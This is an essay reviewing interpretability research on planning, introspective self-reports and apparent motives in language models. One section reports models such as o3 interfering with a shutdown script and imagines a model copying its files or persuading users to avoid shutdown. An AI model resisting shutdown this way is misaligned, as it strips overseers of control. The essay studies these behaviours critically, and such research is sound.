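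The best-known evidence of planning in language models comes from Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet that began, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses the term "improvisation" for the minimal alternative to planning, in which the model writes one word at a time and selects a rhyme only at the end of the line. A model that plans would represent the final word before starting the line, and that representation would influence the words leading up to it.

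Anthropic's researchers found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline token, before Claude had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with that word in 70 per cent of cases. The same kind of intervention had no effect at later tokens in the line.

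The change from "like a starving" to "a powerful" is the most important detail, because if the model were improvising, its first words shouldn't depend on the rhyme it eventually uses. The injections are less informative on their own, as steering results usually are. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or Claude may sometimes improvise.

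A "plan" here may not be a final decision. For a given first line, the activations at the newline are the same each time the model runs. If random sampling then leads to "rabbit" in one run and "habit" in another, those activations must have contained candidates rather than a final choice, and the words Claude sampled next helped determine which one it used.

Someone who thinks the model improvises could say that the "rabbit" features work like a change of topic. They make rabbit-related phrases more likely throughout the line, as mentioning a carrot does, and "rabbit" is then a natural way to finish. On this view, the features cause both the early words and the rhyme, but the early words aren't there to set up the rhyme.

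### Do the early words prepare for the rhyme?

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) looks for planning in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. It distinguishes forward planning, in which a model represents the goal early, from backward planning, in which the model uses that representation to choose the words leading up to the goal.

One experiment tested forward planning by steering each model at the end of the first line, adding the difference between its average activations for two rhyme sounds. Without steering, Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produced the correct one.

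To test backward planning, Maar and colleagues gave the models second lines they had written, without the first line or the final word, and asked them to finish the line. Without the first line, the models had no reason to rhyme, but every model still chose a word with the original rhyme sound more often than chance. The earlier words in the line must therefore have made that sound more likely.

They conclude that this kind of planning is universal and occurs in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. But a model could also produce this result without planning, simply by staying on topic. First lines that end in "night" are often about the dark, and a second line on the same subject will often lead to "light". Steering only partly controls for this, because activations averaged over lines ending in "night" may encode the topic as well as the sound.

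Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found less backward planning in Qwen-3 models. They steered the models by weakening the features for the original rhyme and strengthening those for another, which changed the rhyme in the larger models (8 billion to 14 billion weights). They then kept the words that a steered model had written in the middle of the line, switched the steering off and let the model choose the ending. It returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time. If the steered model had been writing towards the new rhyme, its words should have made the original one harder to reach. Hanna and Ameisen see no strong backward planning in these results, but the results are still consistent with the weak effect that Maar and colleagues measured.

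### A rhyme that most models don't use in advance

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether 14 open models use information stored at the newline, as Claude appeared to. The models came from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families and had up to 70 billion weights. Linear probes could often predict the coming rhyme from the newline, and were more accurate in the largest models. In ordinary text, the same kind of probe predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did, so the predictability of text alone doesn't explain the result.

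They then used activation patching. They gave a model a first line ending in "fright", but replaced the activations at the newline with those from a run in which the line ended in "fear". If those activations guided the rhyme, the second line should end in a word like "appear" instead of one like "night". They also patched the activations at the last word of the first line in the same way. The table gives the percentage of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when they patched every layer at once.

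| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the newline. In every other model, patching it changed the rhyme at most 7 per cent of the time, even where a probe could read the rhyme there. In those cases, the model contained the information but didn't seem to use it.

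In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme at every layer, including late ones. This is evidence against the idea that the models store the rhyme at both the last word and the newline, and use the last word as a backup when the newline is changed. If they did, the newline would already have held the original rhyme by the late layers, and patching the last word there should have had little effect. These models seem to get the rhyme from "fright" while they write the second line, instead of planning it at the newline.

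This explains most of the apparent conflict with Maar and colleagues, who counted successful steering at either the newline or the last word as evidence of forward planning. Steering the last word can make a model process "fright" as if it were "fear". A model that chose its rhyme only when it reached the end of the next line would then still rhyme with "fear". The evidence of planning in most open models therefore depends on effects in the middle of that line, which are weak or open to another explanation.

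In Gemma-3-27B, control over the rhyme moved from the last word to the newline at around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced this to five attention heads that copy information from the word to the newline. Patching only the route through these heads changed the rhyme 57 per cent of the time, which is 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the newline's whole residual stream at the best single layer. Patching random sets of heads had no effect. The experiment used only five pairs of first lines, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the contrast with the other models is too large to be explained by the small sample.

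This result is also consistent with a modest form of improvisation, in which the heads copy only the sound "-ight" to the newline and Gemma starts choosing a word much later. Ma and Rui measured whether the line ended in the right sound, not whether Gemma had chosen a particular word in advance. A researcher could separate these possibilities with two first lines that end in the same sound but usually lead to different rhyme words, such as "height" and "night". If swapping the newline's activations also swapped the rhyme words and changed the phrases leading up to them, Gemma would be choosing the word in advance, as Claude appeared to do with "rabbit". If the rhyme words stayed the same, the newline would probably hold only the sound.

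## Are a model's self-reports and apparent motives what they seem?

Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but Anthropic's trace of the computation showed no sign of a carry. In Eftekharizadeh's experiments, models rarely mentioned the cue that had changed their answers. Language models have learned from huge amounts of text how people describe their thoughts and intentions. Any psychological explanation of what a model says therefore has a minimal alternative, which is that the model is repeating how people talk.

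To test a self-report, researchers need to know what was happening inside the model and ensure that the model can't infer the answer from the prompt alone. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows how easily the second condition fails. It re-examines an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues in which a model saw sentences with labels based on its own activations and had to predict the labels of new sentences. On one set of labels, simple classifiers did at least as well as the model using only the sentences' embeddings, which contain nothing that later layers have computed, so success need not mean that the model had access to its own activations. For another set, Singh and colleagues removed the connection between the labels and the sentences' meanings, and the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the most common label.

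### Planting a thought

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by changing the activations of Claude models while keeping the prompt the same. For each of 50 randomly chosen words, such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was about to discuss that word and subtracted the average for other words. Adding this vector to the model's activations is a form of steering that Lindsey calls concept injection. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

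A trial counted as a success if the model coherently answered yes before mentioning the injected concept, and then identified it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best injection layer and strength. None of the publicly released models reported detecting anything in 100 trials without an injection, which puts the true false-positive rate below about 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

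The timing of the model's report matters because injecting a concept also makes a model more likely to write about it. In one failed trial, Claude denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, remarked that this was odd and changed its answer. Anyone reading the transcript could have drawn the same conclusion. If the model reports an injection before the concept has affected the text, the transcript up to that point matches one from a trial without an injection, so the different answer must come from the activations.

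Lindsey also requires the report to come from an internal representation of the state, rather than directly from the state. A model steered towards "love" might begin "I am thinking about" and add "love" only because steering has made it the most likely next word. Asking the model whether it notices an unusual thought makes this shortcut harder, because steering towards "love" doesn't by itself make "yes" more likely. Lindsey treats this as indirect evidence and did not find the representation itself.

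### Could it be a tendency to say yes?

Injecting a vector might make Claude more likely to say yes to any question. To check, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which Claude normally answers no, and Claude did not say yes more often. Claude might also have said yes just to get a chance to talk about the injected concept, so Lindsey tried a prompt that invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Claude still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

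Smaller models fail this kind of control. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, measured how much an injection shifted the balance between the two answers:

$$\Delta=\big[\mathrm{logit}(\text{Yes})-\mathrm{logit}(\text{No})\big]_{\text{injected}}-\big[\mathrm{logit}(\text{Yes})-\mathrm{logit}(\text{No})\big]_{\text{baseline}}$$

They compared how far the model's answers shifted towards "yes" on a question about injected thoughts and on questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. A general shift towards "yes" explained the whole effect. They note that this may not apply to a model as large as Claude Opus 4.

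Even in large models, the result depends on how closely the control question resembles the question about injected thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Simple factual questions revealed little bias towards "yes". But at many layers, the model answered yes as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injected thought as when asked about itself. At one of the better settings, Qwen answered yes 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often about its own injected thoughts at those settings, so there was a real effect, but a study that used only simple factual questions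 as controls would have overestimated it.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested a more specific version of the "yes" explanation, in which a single direction $g$ in the activations promotes "yes" and injecting a vector $v$ pushes the answer by an amount proportional to $g\cdot v$. Injecting $-v$ would then push the answer equally far the other way, so $v$ and $-v$ could not both produce a report of an injected thought. They took pairs of concepts that Gemma-3-27B often detected and injected the difference between them in both directions. Both directions produced a report in 23.3 per cent of 1,000 pairs, which a single "yes" direction can't explain.

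Asking a question with more than two answers also avoids the problem. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) showed a model ten sentences, injected a vector into the activations for one of them and asked which sentence it was. The text was the same wherever they injected the vector, so it gave no clue to the answer, and a bias towards "yes" would not help. The models did very well when the injection was at an early layer.

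But this task may be too easy to show much. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have released versions from throughout its training. They trained a linear probe to find which of nine sentences had been altered, using activations from the position where the model would answer. The vector injected to alter the sentence was four times as long as a typical activation.

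| Stage of training | Probe's accuracy (%) | Model's own accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3 | 11.1 (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1 | 89.6 |

The probe reached 37.2 per cent accuracy even before training began, compared with 11.3 per cent when the labels were scrambled. A large injection therefore leaves a detectable trace that the architecture carries forward, and a model only has to learn to read it. The model still reported an internal state correctly 89.6 per cent of the time, but this isn't much evidence that it could report on something subtler, such as why it chose an answer. Its accuracy also fell to 37.7 per cent when the injection came at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

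### Noticing a disturbance

A model that appears to detect an injected thought might only be detecting that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues point out that these two explanations make the same predictions if every trial is either normal or steered. They added trials with unmodified activations but an unusual prompt, which told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

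Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original task, with very few false positives, but they also often reported an injected thought in the new trials. These reports weren't clearly mistakes, because the only other option was to report nothing unusual, so Singh and colleagues added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and favoured the injection answer, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. A general sensitivity to irregularities would explain these results.

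Singh and colleagues distinguish between knowing that one has a thought and knowing where it came from. Someone can notice a tune in her head without knowing whether she heard it on the radio. The models' failure on the three-way task removes the main reason for thinking that their reports track injections in particular, but it doesn't show that they can't represent their own states.

Lederman and Mahowald also found that models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. The most common wrong guess was "apple", which made up 74.8 per cent of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21.3 per cent of Llama's. If the models had some access to the content, we would expect near misses instead, such as "toast" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance and then make up its content, much as the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson thought people do when they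 explain their own behaviour. On this view, a model names the right concept only because the injection makes it talk about that concept.

The wrong guesses of "apple" are weaker evidence than they look, because a model with access to the content would tend to guess correctly, and its correct answers would not appear among the wrong guesses. A better test stopped steering at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. The rate of detection hardly changed, but with injections in the middle and later layers, Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often. With injections at earlier layers (20 to 40), it mentioned the concept about as often as before, so some information about the content must have survived in what the model had already computed.

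In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, then measured how much information the model's later choice of concept carried about the injected one. It carried 0.61 bits, or 1.05 bits when the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. The choice would carry no information if the model could only detect that something had been injected, and $\log_2 9\approx 3.17$ bits if it always identified the concept. The document also raised detection from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, with only 0.6 per cent more false positives.

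This rules out the idea that the model registers only noise. But Lederman and Mahowald object that the earlier injection could make the model more likely to mention a concept even if it doesn't recognise the concept as injected. We know that information about the content reaches the answer, but not whether it passes through anything like a representation of "a thought about bread".

### A mechanism that switches off "no"

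Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism itself in Gemma-3-27B. They found features in the later MLPs, which they call gates, that promote the answer "no". The gates are most active when there is no injection and become less active as an injection gets stronger, in either direction. Hundreds of thousands of earlier features, the evidence carriers, each respond to injections along particular directions and suppress the gates. In simplified form, a gate's activation is

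$$G=\max\Big(0,\;G_0-\sum_i w_i e_i\Big)$$

where $G_0$ is its normal level, $e_i$ is the activation of carrier $i$ and $w_i$ is how strongly that carrier suppresses the gate.

The interventions support this account. Returning the top-ranked gates to their normal activations during an injection reduced detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Setting them to their injection activations when nothing had been injected made the model report a thought up to 25.1 per cent of the time. Ablating the 200 features that most promoted "yes" had no meaningful effect, so the injection seems to work mainly by removing a "no" response.

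This mechanism would also explain many of the model's "apple" answers. Different concepts activate different carriers, but the gate receives only their weighted sum, so a large total shows that something is wrong but not what. Macar and colleagues found that naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

The result counts strongly against the idea that Gemma only repeats how people talk about their thoughts, because its answer depends on an internal mechanism that responds to its activations. It is much less clear whether this mechanism amounts to introspection. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation passes a threshold. This rule would be reliable and depend on the internal state, but few people would say that it represented that state. The gates are more complicated, but they too could respond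 to the state without representing it. Recording the gates while the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with bread would be an informative test. If they switch off then too, they detect irregularities in general.

Imitation still matters in some settings. When Macar and colleagues asked Gemma to write a scene in which an AI reports on its internal state, it confabulated. The untuned version of Gemma, trained only to predict text, claimed to detect an injected thought in 42.3 per cent of trials without an injection and about as often in trials with one. Gemma could tell the two apart only after training on preferences between pairs of responses. A model's denials aren't very informative either. Removing the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false positives rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

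Other self-reports may use other mechanisms. In another experiment, Lindsey asked Claude for the first word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but forced its answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". Claude normally said that this was an accident. If Lindsey had injected "bread" into its activations while it read the sentence, Claude more often claimed that it had meant to say the word. Injecting a different word did not have the same effect, nor did injecting "bread" after the answer.

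A mechanism that only detects disturbances can't explain this result, because the result depended on which concept was injected and when. A narrow mechanism might still explain it, such as one that compares the word in the transcript with what the model had been about to predict. This would help the model detect when a user has written part of its response. The effect was strongest at an earlier layer than the one that worked best for injected thoughts. Lindsey suggests that the most mundane explanation of all the results is a collection of separate circuits, each supporting one narrow ability.

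### A workspace inside the model?

A single system that made many kinds of information available for report would be a much richer explanation. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed something similar for people. According to his global workspace theory, many specialised processes run unconsciously in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that makes it available to all of them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) applies this idea to language models, proposing that the representations a model can put into words form such a workspace.

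Wide availability alone would be weak evidence for a workspace, because the residual stream makes information available to every later layer by design. Rubin and colleagues found that untrained networks carry traces of an injection to tokens hundreds of positions later. To resemble a workspace more closely, a model would need a limit on how much information is widely available at once, so that one item displaces another. This information would also have to differ from information that the model uses but cannot report, and the model would have to be able to use it flexibly. For instance, if a researcher replaced a representation of France with one of Italy, the model's answers about the capital, the language and the food should all change.

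A network with these properties would have a general mechanism for sharing information, so its behaviour would have a rich explanation in the computational sense. That mechanism would also give us some reason to trust the network's reports about what was in the workspace, but not its reports about processes outside it. For example, if Claude's last-digit path lay outside the workspace, Claude could correctly report 95 as the answer and still be wrong about how it calculated it.

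Inferring conscious experience from this structure is much harder. The inference assumes that global workspace theory is true of people, and that the structure is sufficient for consciousness in a system that otherwise differs greatly from a brain. Theories that tie consciousness to biology reject the second assumption. The inference is also a version of the argument by analogy. A shared store of information is useful for writing coherent text, so training might produce one with or without any experience. Lindsey similarly says that concept injection could arguably provide evidence of access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reasoning and report, but doesn't provide direct evidence of subjective experience.

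### Self-preservation or unclear instructions?

Apparent motives raise the same problem as self-reports, because models have learned from many stories in which a machine fights to stay switched on. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer they were working on was about to shut down. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, interfered with the shutdown script and carried on working. This looked like self-preservation.

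Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, proposed in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that ambiguous instructions could explain the interference without a self-preservation motive. The prompt asked the model to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but did not make clear which took priority. In its written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to treat finishing the problems as its main task and the shutdown as an obstacle. When the researchers told the models explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority, even if some problems remained unsolved, Gemini stopped interfering, as did o3 and o4-mini.

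This is good evidence against a drive to survive that overrides instructions, at least in that environment, but weaker evidence against one that gives way to clear instructions. An employee who would rather stay in the office may still leave when her manager tells her to, and her leaving wouldn't show that she had only been confused about the rules. Palisade later reported that some models interfered even after explicit instructions not to, so unclear priorities may not explain every case.

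The original experiment also couldn't separate wanting to keep running from wanting to finish the task, because the shutdown threatened both. The following invented situations would separate them:

| Situation | If the model aims to keep running | If it aims to finish the task |
|---|---|---|
| The task is complete and the shutdown is permanent | Interferes | Complies |
| Another model will finish the task and the shutdown is permanent | Interferes | Complies |
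| The shutdown cancels the task but the model moves to another machine | Complies | Interferes |

A model imitating stories about rebellious machines might fit neither column. Its behaviour would depend more on whether the prompt resembled such a story, so it might interfere when the message read "you will be switched off for ever" and comply when it read "process 4172 will end". Researchers could test for this by running all three situations with both wordings.

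### The comparison with ape language

In the 1970s, researchers taught signs to chimpanzees and reported that some had begun to use language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. She might have invented a compound word, or she might have noticed some water and then a bird. Another, Nim, produced long strings of signs, but when the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings, he found that much of Nim's signing followed prompts from his teachers and often copied them.

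*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) argues that research on scheming risks repeating the mistakes of early ape-language research, which attributed human traits too readily, relied on anecdotes, and lacked a strong theory of what would count as evidence. A transcript in which a model plots against its developers is an anecdote, like the report that the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Unless we know how often the model does this, and what it does when it has nothing to gain, we can't tell whether it is planning or only imitating a plan. Williams and colleagues list a related open question: whether current models have the cognitive states that lying requires.

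The criticism is fair for studies that report striking transcripts without controls. But safety researchers can reply that a model's behaviour matters whatever explains it. If a model disables a shutdown script in 1 per cent of runs, about 100 of every 10,000 runs will leave a machine running that should have stopped, whether the model wanted to survive, misread its instructions or was acting out a story. In each case, the developer has reason to limit what the model can do. The people who trained Washoe couldn't make this reply, because their claim about her was false if her signs weren't language.

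That reply justifies precautions, but it doesn't show which ones will work. If the model was confused about priorities, a clearer prompt should fix the problem. If it was imitating a story, changing the wording might help. If it had a stable aim of staying on, it might comply with clear instructions but look for another way to stay on when they were unclear, so removing its access to the script would achieve little. The explanation matters because the developer can use it to predict what the model will do in untested situations.

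### What a stable goal would look like from inside

Evidence from inside the model could help to separate these explanations. A researcher might start with pairs of prompts that mention a shutdown in nearly the same words, where the shutdown would end the model's operation in only one of them. If the model has a goal of staying on, some internal state should differ between the two. The same state should appear when the model faces the threat while writing software, answering email or solving maths problems, and when the prompt describes the threat without the word "shutdown". If the state appeared only with the original script, that would favour the explanation that the model is responding to that particular prompt.

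Finding such a state would show only that the model represents the threat. As with Chalmers' example of "kill humans", it wouldn't show that this was a goal, because a model that intended to comply would also need to represent what it was complying with. The next step would be to remove the state, which should make the model stop interfering in all these settings without making it worse at the task. Removing a control direction fitted with scrambled labels should not have that effect. Steering the model until it resists would be much weaker evidence.

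A goal should also lead to different actions in different circumstances. If the researcher blocks access to the shutdown script, a model that aims to stay on might copy its files, persuade the user to wait or claim that the work isn't finished. If one internal state contributes to all these actions, and removing it makes them all less frequent, a single goal is a better explanation than a separate habit for each. Whiten makes the same kind of argument for intervening variables in animals.

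The clarified instructions in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's study could be used to test further whether the model was confused or had a goal that the instructions overrode. If it was only confused, clarifying the priorities should remove the state that led it to interfere. If it had a goal, that state should remain, but something else should stop it from affecting the action. Look-ahead in the chess network's "forgotten puzzles" seemed to be overridden in this way. A researcher could look for the overriding state in the language model and disable it. If the model then interfered again while still representing the instruction correctly, that would be evidence of a suppressed goal.

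An internal state that influences a model's actions might still represent the goal of a character the model is playing. A researcher could test this by asking the model to write as a human assistant, as a program indifferent to its own future, and as itself, while keeping the task and the threat of being switched off the same. If the state influenced the model's actions only when the prompt suggested a machine that feared being switched off, the goal would belong to the role. If the state had the same influence in every role, including those where the goal made no sense, the model would be keeping the goal across prompts.

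## Which evidence should decide between two explanations?

Evidence favours a rich explanation over a minimal one only if it is more probable under the rich explanation. A model's right answers rarely do this, because people propose both kinds of explanation to account for those answers. The cases in the previous sections suggest six criteria for finding better evidence.

| Criterion | Why it matters | How it can mislead |
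|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs | The explanations differ mainly in how far the capacity extends | The unseen inputs may still fall within the narrower mechanism's range |
| Predicting new interventions | Mechanisms that give the same answers can respond differently to the same change | The change may activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use |
| Surviving matched nulls | An effect should disappear when the variable under test is absent | The control may keep part of the variable, or miss the confound that matters |
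| Covering the whole behaviour, including errors | Rival mechanisms often agree on right answers but make different mistakes | Some errors have other causes, such as how the text is split into tokens |
| Precision | A specific prediction is less likely to come true by luck | A rival may make the same specific prediction |
| Economy | With enough extra parts, an explanation can fit any result | The shortest description of the answers may not describe the mechanism |

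Unseen inputs matter most when two properties always occur together in the training data. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a translation model whose training data mention only men who are doctors and doctors who are men. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine *el* in Spanish. The neuron might detect doctors, which would be a bias, or men, which would not. Switching it off would remove *el* in either case, but testing it on sentences about female doctors or male cooks would show which property it detects.

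### Predicting which rule a network has learned

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network's internals on familiar inputs could predict its behaviour on unfamiliar ones, using 270 small transformers trained to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. In the training data, every valid string was properly nested, like (()), and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore succeed by checking the nesting or merely by counting. A network that counts would accept the string )( because it has one bracket of each kind, while a network that checks nesting would reject it because the closing bracket comes first.

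All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings. On 1,000 strings like )(, some largely followed the nesting rule and others counted brackets. Another 18 networks accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. None of them had used this shortcut on familiar strings, where it would have caused many errors. A network may therefore apply a different rule to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones.

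To predict which rule each network would follow, Li and colleagues used only familiar strings to look for attention heads that picked out the positions where more brackets had closed than opened. Among the two- and three-layer networks, 96 per cent of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings, as the nesting rule requires. But only 68 per cent of the networks that rejected most of the new strings had such a head.

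They then made predictions for held-out networks and compared the heads with two other sources of information. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Basis for the prediction | Held-back networks with familiar training settings | Held-back networks with new training settings |
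|---|---|---|
| Training settings, such as the number of layers | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Whether the network has such a head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The training settings were the best guide except when they were new. They were then almost useless, and the internal evidence held up better. However, general statistics unrelated to nesting did slightly better than the heads, so the results support looking inside a network more clearly than they support this interpretation of what is there.

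An attention head's behaviour can also predict which rule a network follows even if the head doesn't help carry out that rule. When Li and colleagues made every head spread its attention evenly, networks with one type of head followed the nesting rule less often, as expected, but networks with another type followed it more often. This difference appeared when they sorted the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they sorted them by their behaviour on familiar strings, which was the basis for the predictions, spreading attention evenly tended to make networks with either type follow the rule less often.

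The same intervention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). An ablation study limited to familiar strings would therefore have been a poor guide to what these networks relied on for new ones.

Li and colleagues found a similar head in 79 small language models that turned statements into questions. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that uses the grammar should begin the question with "Does", while one that moves the first auxiliary verb should begin it with "Doesn't". The head predicted, with a score of 0.76, which models used the grammar, but disabling it changed almost nothing.

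These experiments had the advantage of many networks to compare and a short list of rules the networks might have learned. Nobody can train hundreds of frontier models for comparison, or list the rules such a model might use to give advice. The competition that Štefánik and colleagues propose would be a harder test. They plan to use 30 unpublished olympiad problems and at least eight strong models, which would give about 240 cases.

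### Checking whether a known mechanism still works

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a known mechanism still works on unfamiliar prompts. In one task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to say whether the price of an item fell between two limits. The proposed algorithm checks the price against each limit and combines the results. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find the internal states that corresponded to these checks.

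Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, takes one of these states from a new prompt and inserts it into several prompts the model has already answered correctly. If the answers to those prompts change as the algorithm predicts, the model has probably computed the state properly, and its answer to the new prompt is more likely to be right.

The table shows how well four methods distinguished right answers from wrong ones, first on familiar prompts and then on prompts with a lira sign in place of the dollar sign. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

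| Method | Dollar sign | Lira sign |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its first few tokens | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Probe on the algorithm's variables | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

Both probes did better than the simulation on familiar prompts but much worse after the change. One probe read the same variables that the simulation used, so finding the right place in the network was not enough. On this task, it also helped to test whether the later layers could still use the information there.

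Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten such changes, which were spread over five tasks. It can also work with partial knowledge of a mechanism. On multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the researchers knew little more than how the model selected an option. After they added distracting text, the simulation still scored 0.810, compared with 0.770 for the model's confidence. The simulation did worse than confidence on an instruction-following task with longer prompts (0.860 against 0.931).

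This is good evidence that knowing a mechanism helps detect where it fails. It is weaker evidence that the mechanism is rich, because the same method could monitor a narrow heuristic. The method also detects errors only as they occur, since it requires running the model on each new prompt, whereas Li and colleagues predicted how networks would treat strings before running the networks on them.

Huang and colleagues also found that some states in early layers had high interchange-intervention accuracy but were poor predictors of whether the model's answer was right. This is probably because the model computed those states easily in every case and made its errors later. If two states do equally well on interventions, Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the one that better predicts the model's behaviour.

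### Matching the claim to the evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often ask one causal question and answer an easier one. It uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of question, and illustrates the ladder with a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Kind of question | Example | What a positive answer supports |
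|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations differ when the model refuses? | Researchers can read refusal from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often it refuses? | This change affects refusal on the prompts tested |
| Counterfactual | Would the model have refused this particular prompt if its activations had been different? | The change would have produced a refusal in this case |

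Evidence on one rung of the causal ladder doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. Probing usually provides evidence on the lowest rung, and ablation, patching and steering on the middle one. Evidence on the same rung as the claim may still fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet would separate them. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating exactly what quantity an experiment measures, which interventions it allows, and which explanations it can't distinguish.

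In one study, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, labelled 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to measure how often papers overstate their evidence. Of the claims that could be scored, 53.5 per cent were worded more strongly than the method supported. This figure is uncertain because seven language models that labelled the same claims agreed only moderately. It also depends on counting "encodes" and "represents" as counterfactual claims, although many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can read something. When conventional phrases like these were read more leniently, the figure fell to 47 per cent.

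Counterfactuals, the top rung, are also easier to test in a network than in most things scientists study. A doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it, but a researcher can run the same prompt twice and change one activation the second time. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to test. To find out whether a model would have refused if it had recognised a request as harmful, a researcher must know which change to the activations amounts to recognising harm. Joshi and colleagues are right that interventions alone don't show which change that is.

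An explanation that names a variable, such as a carry, makes a causal claim, and no number of associations would establish it. Li and colleagues' results seem to favour associations, which predicted behaviour that the causal tests on familiar strings barely revealed. But they were asking how far a capacity extends, and an association that has been reliable across many networks can help answer that.

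### Precision, errors and economy

Some of the criteria can be stated mathematically. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws on the philosophy of science to list explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. It treats falsifiability as essential. For choosing between explanations, it gives most weight to simplicity, success on data unavailable when the explanation was proposed, and how hard the explanation is to vary.

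They define the precision of an explanation $E$ as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(x\mid E)\big]$$

This is the average log probability that $E$ gives to the data if $E$ is true. It is high when the predictions concentrate on a few outcomes. For example, the school algorithm predicts that the model will answer 75 to 47 + 38 if a researcher sets the carry to zero. Suppose the rival explanation is that the intervention merely disrupts the model, making all 178 wrong sums in the possible range equally likely. An answer of 75 would then be 178 times as probable under the school algorithm.

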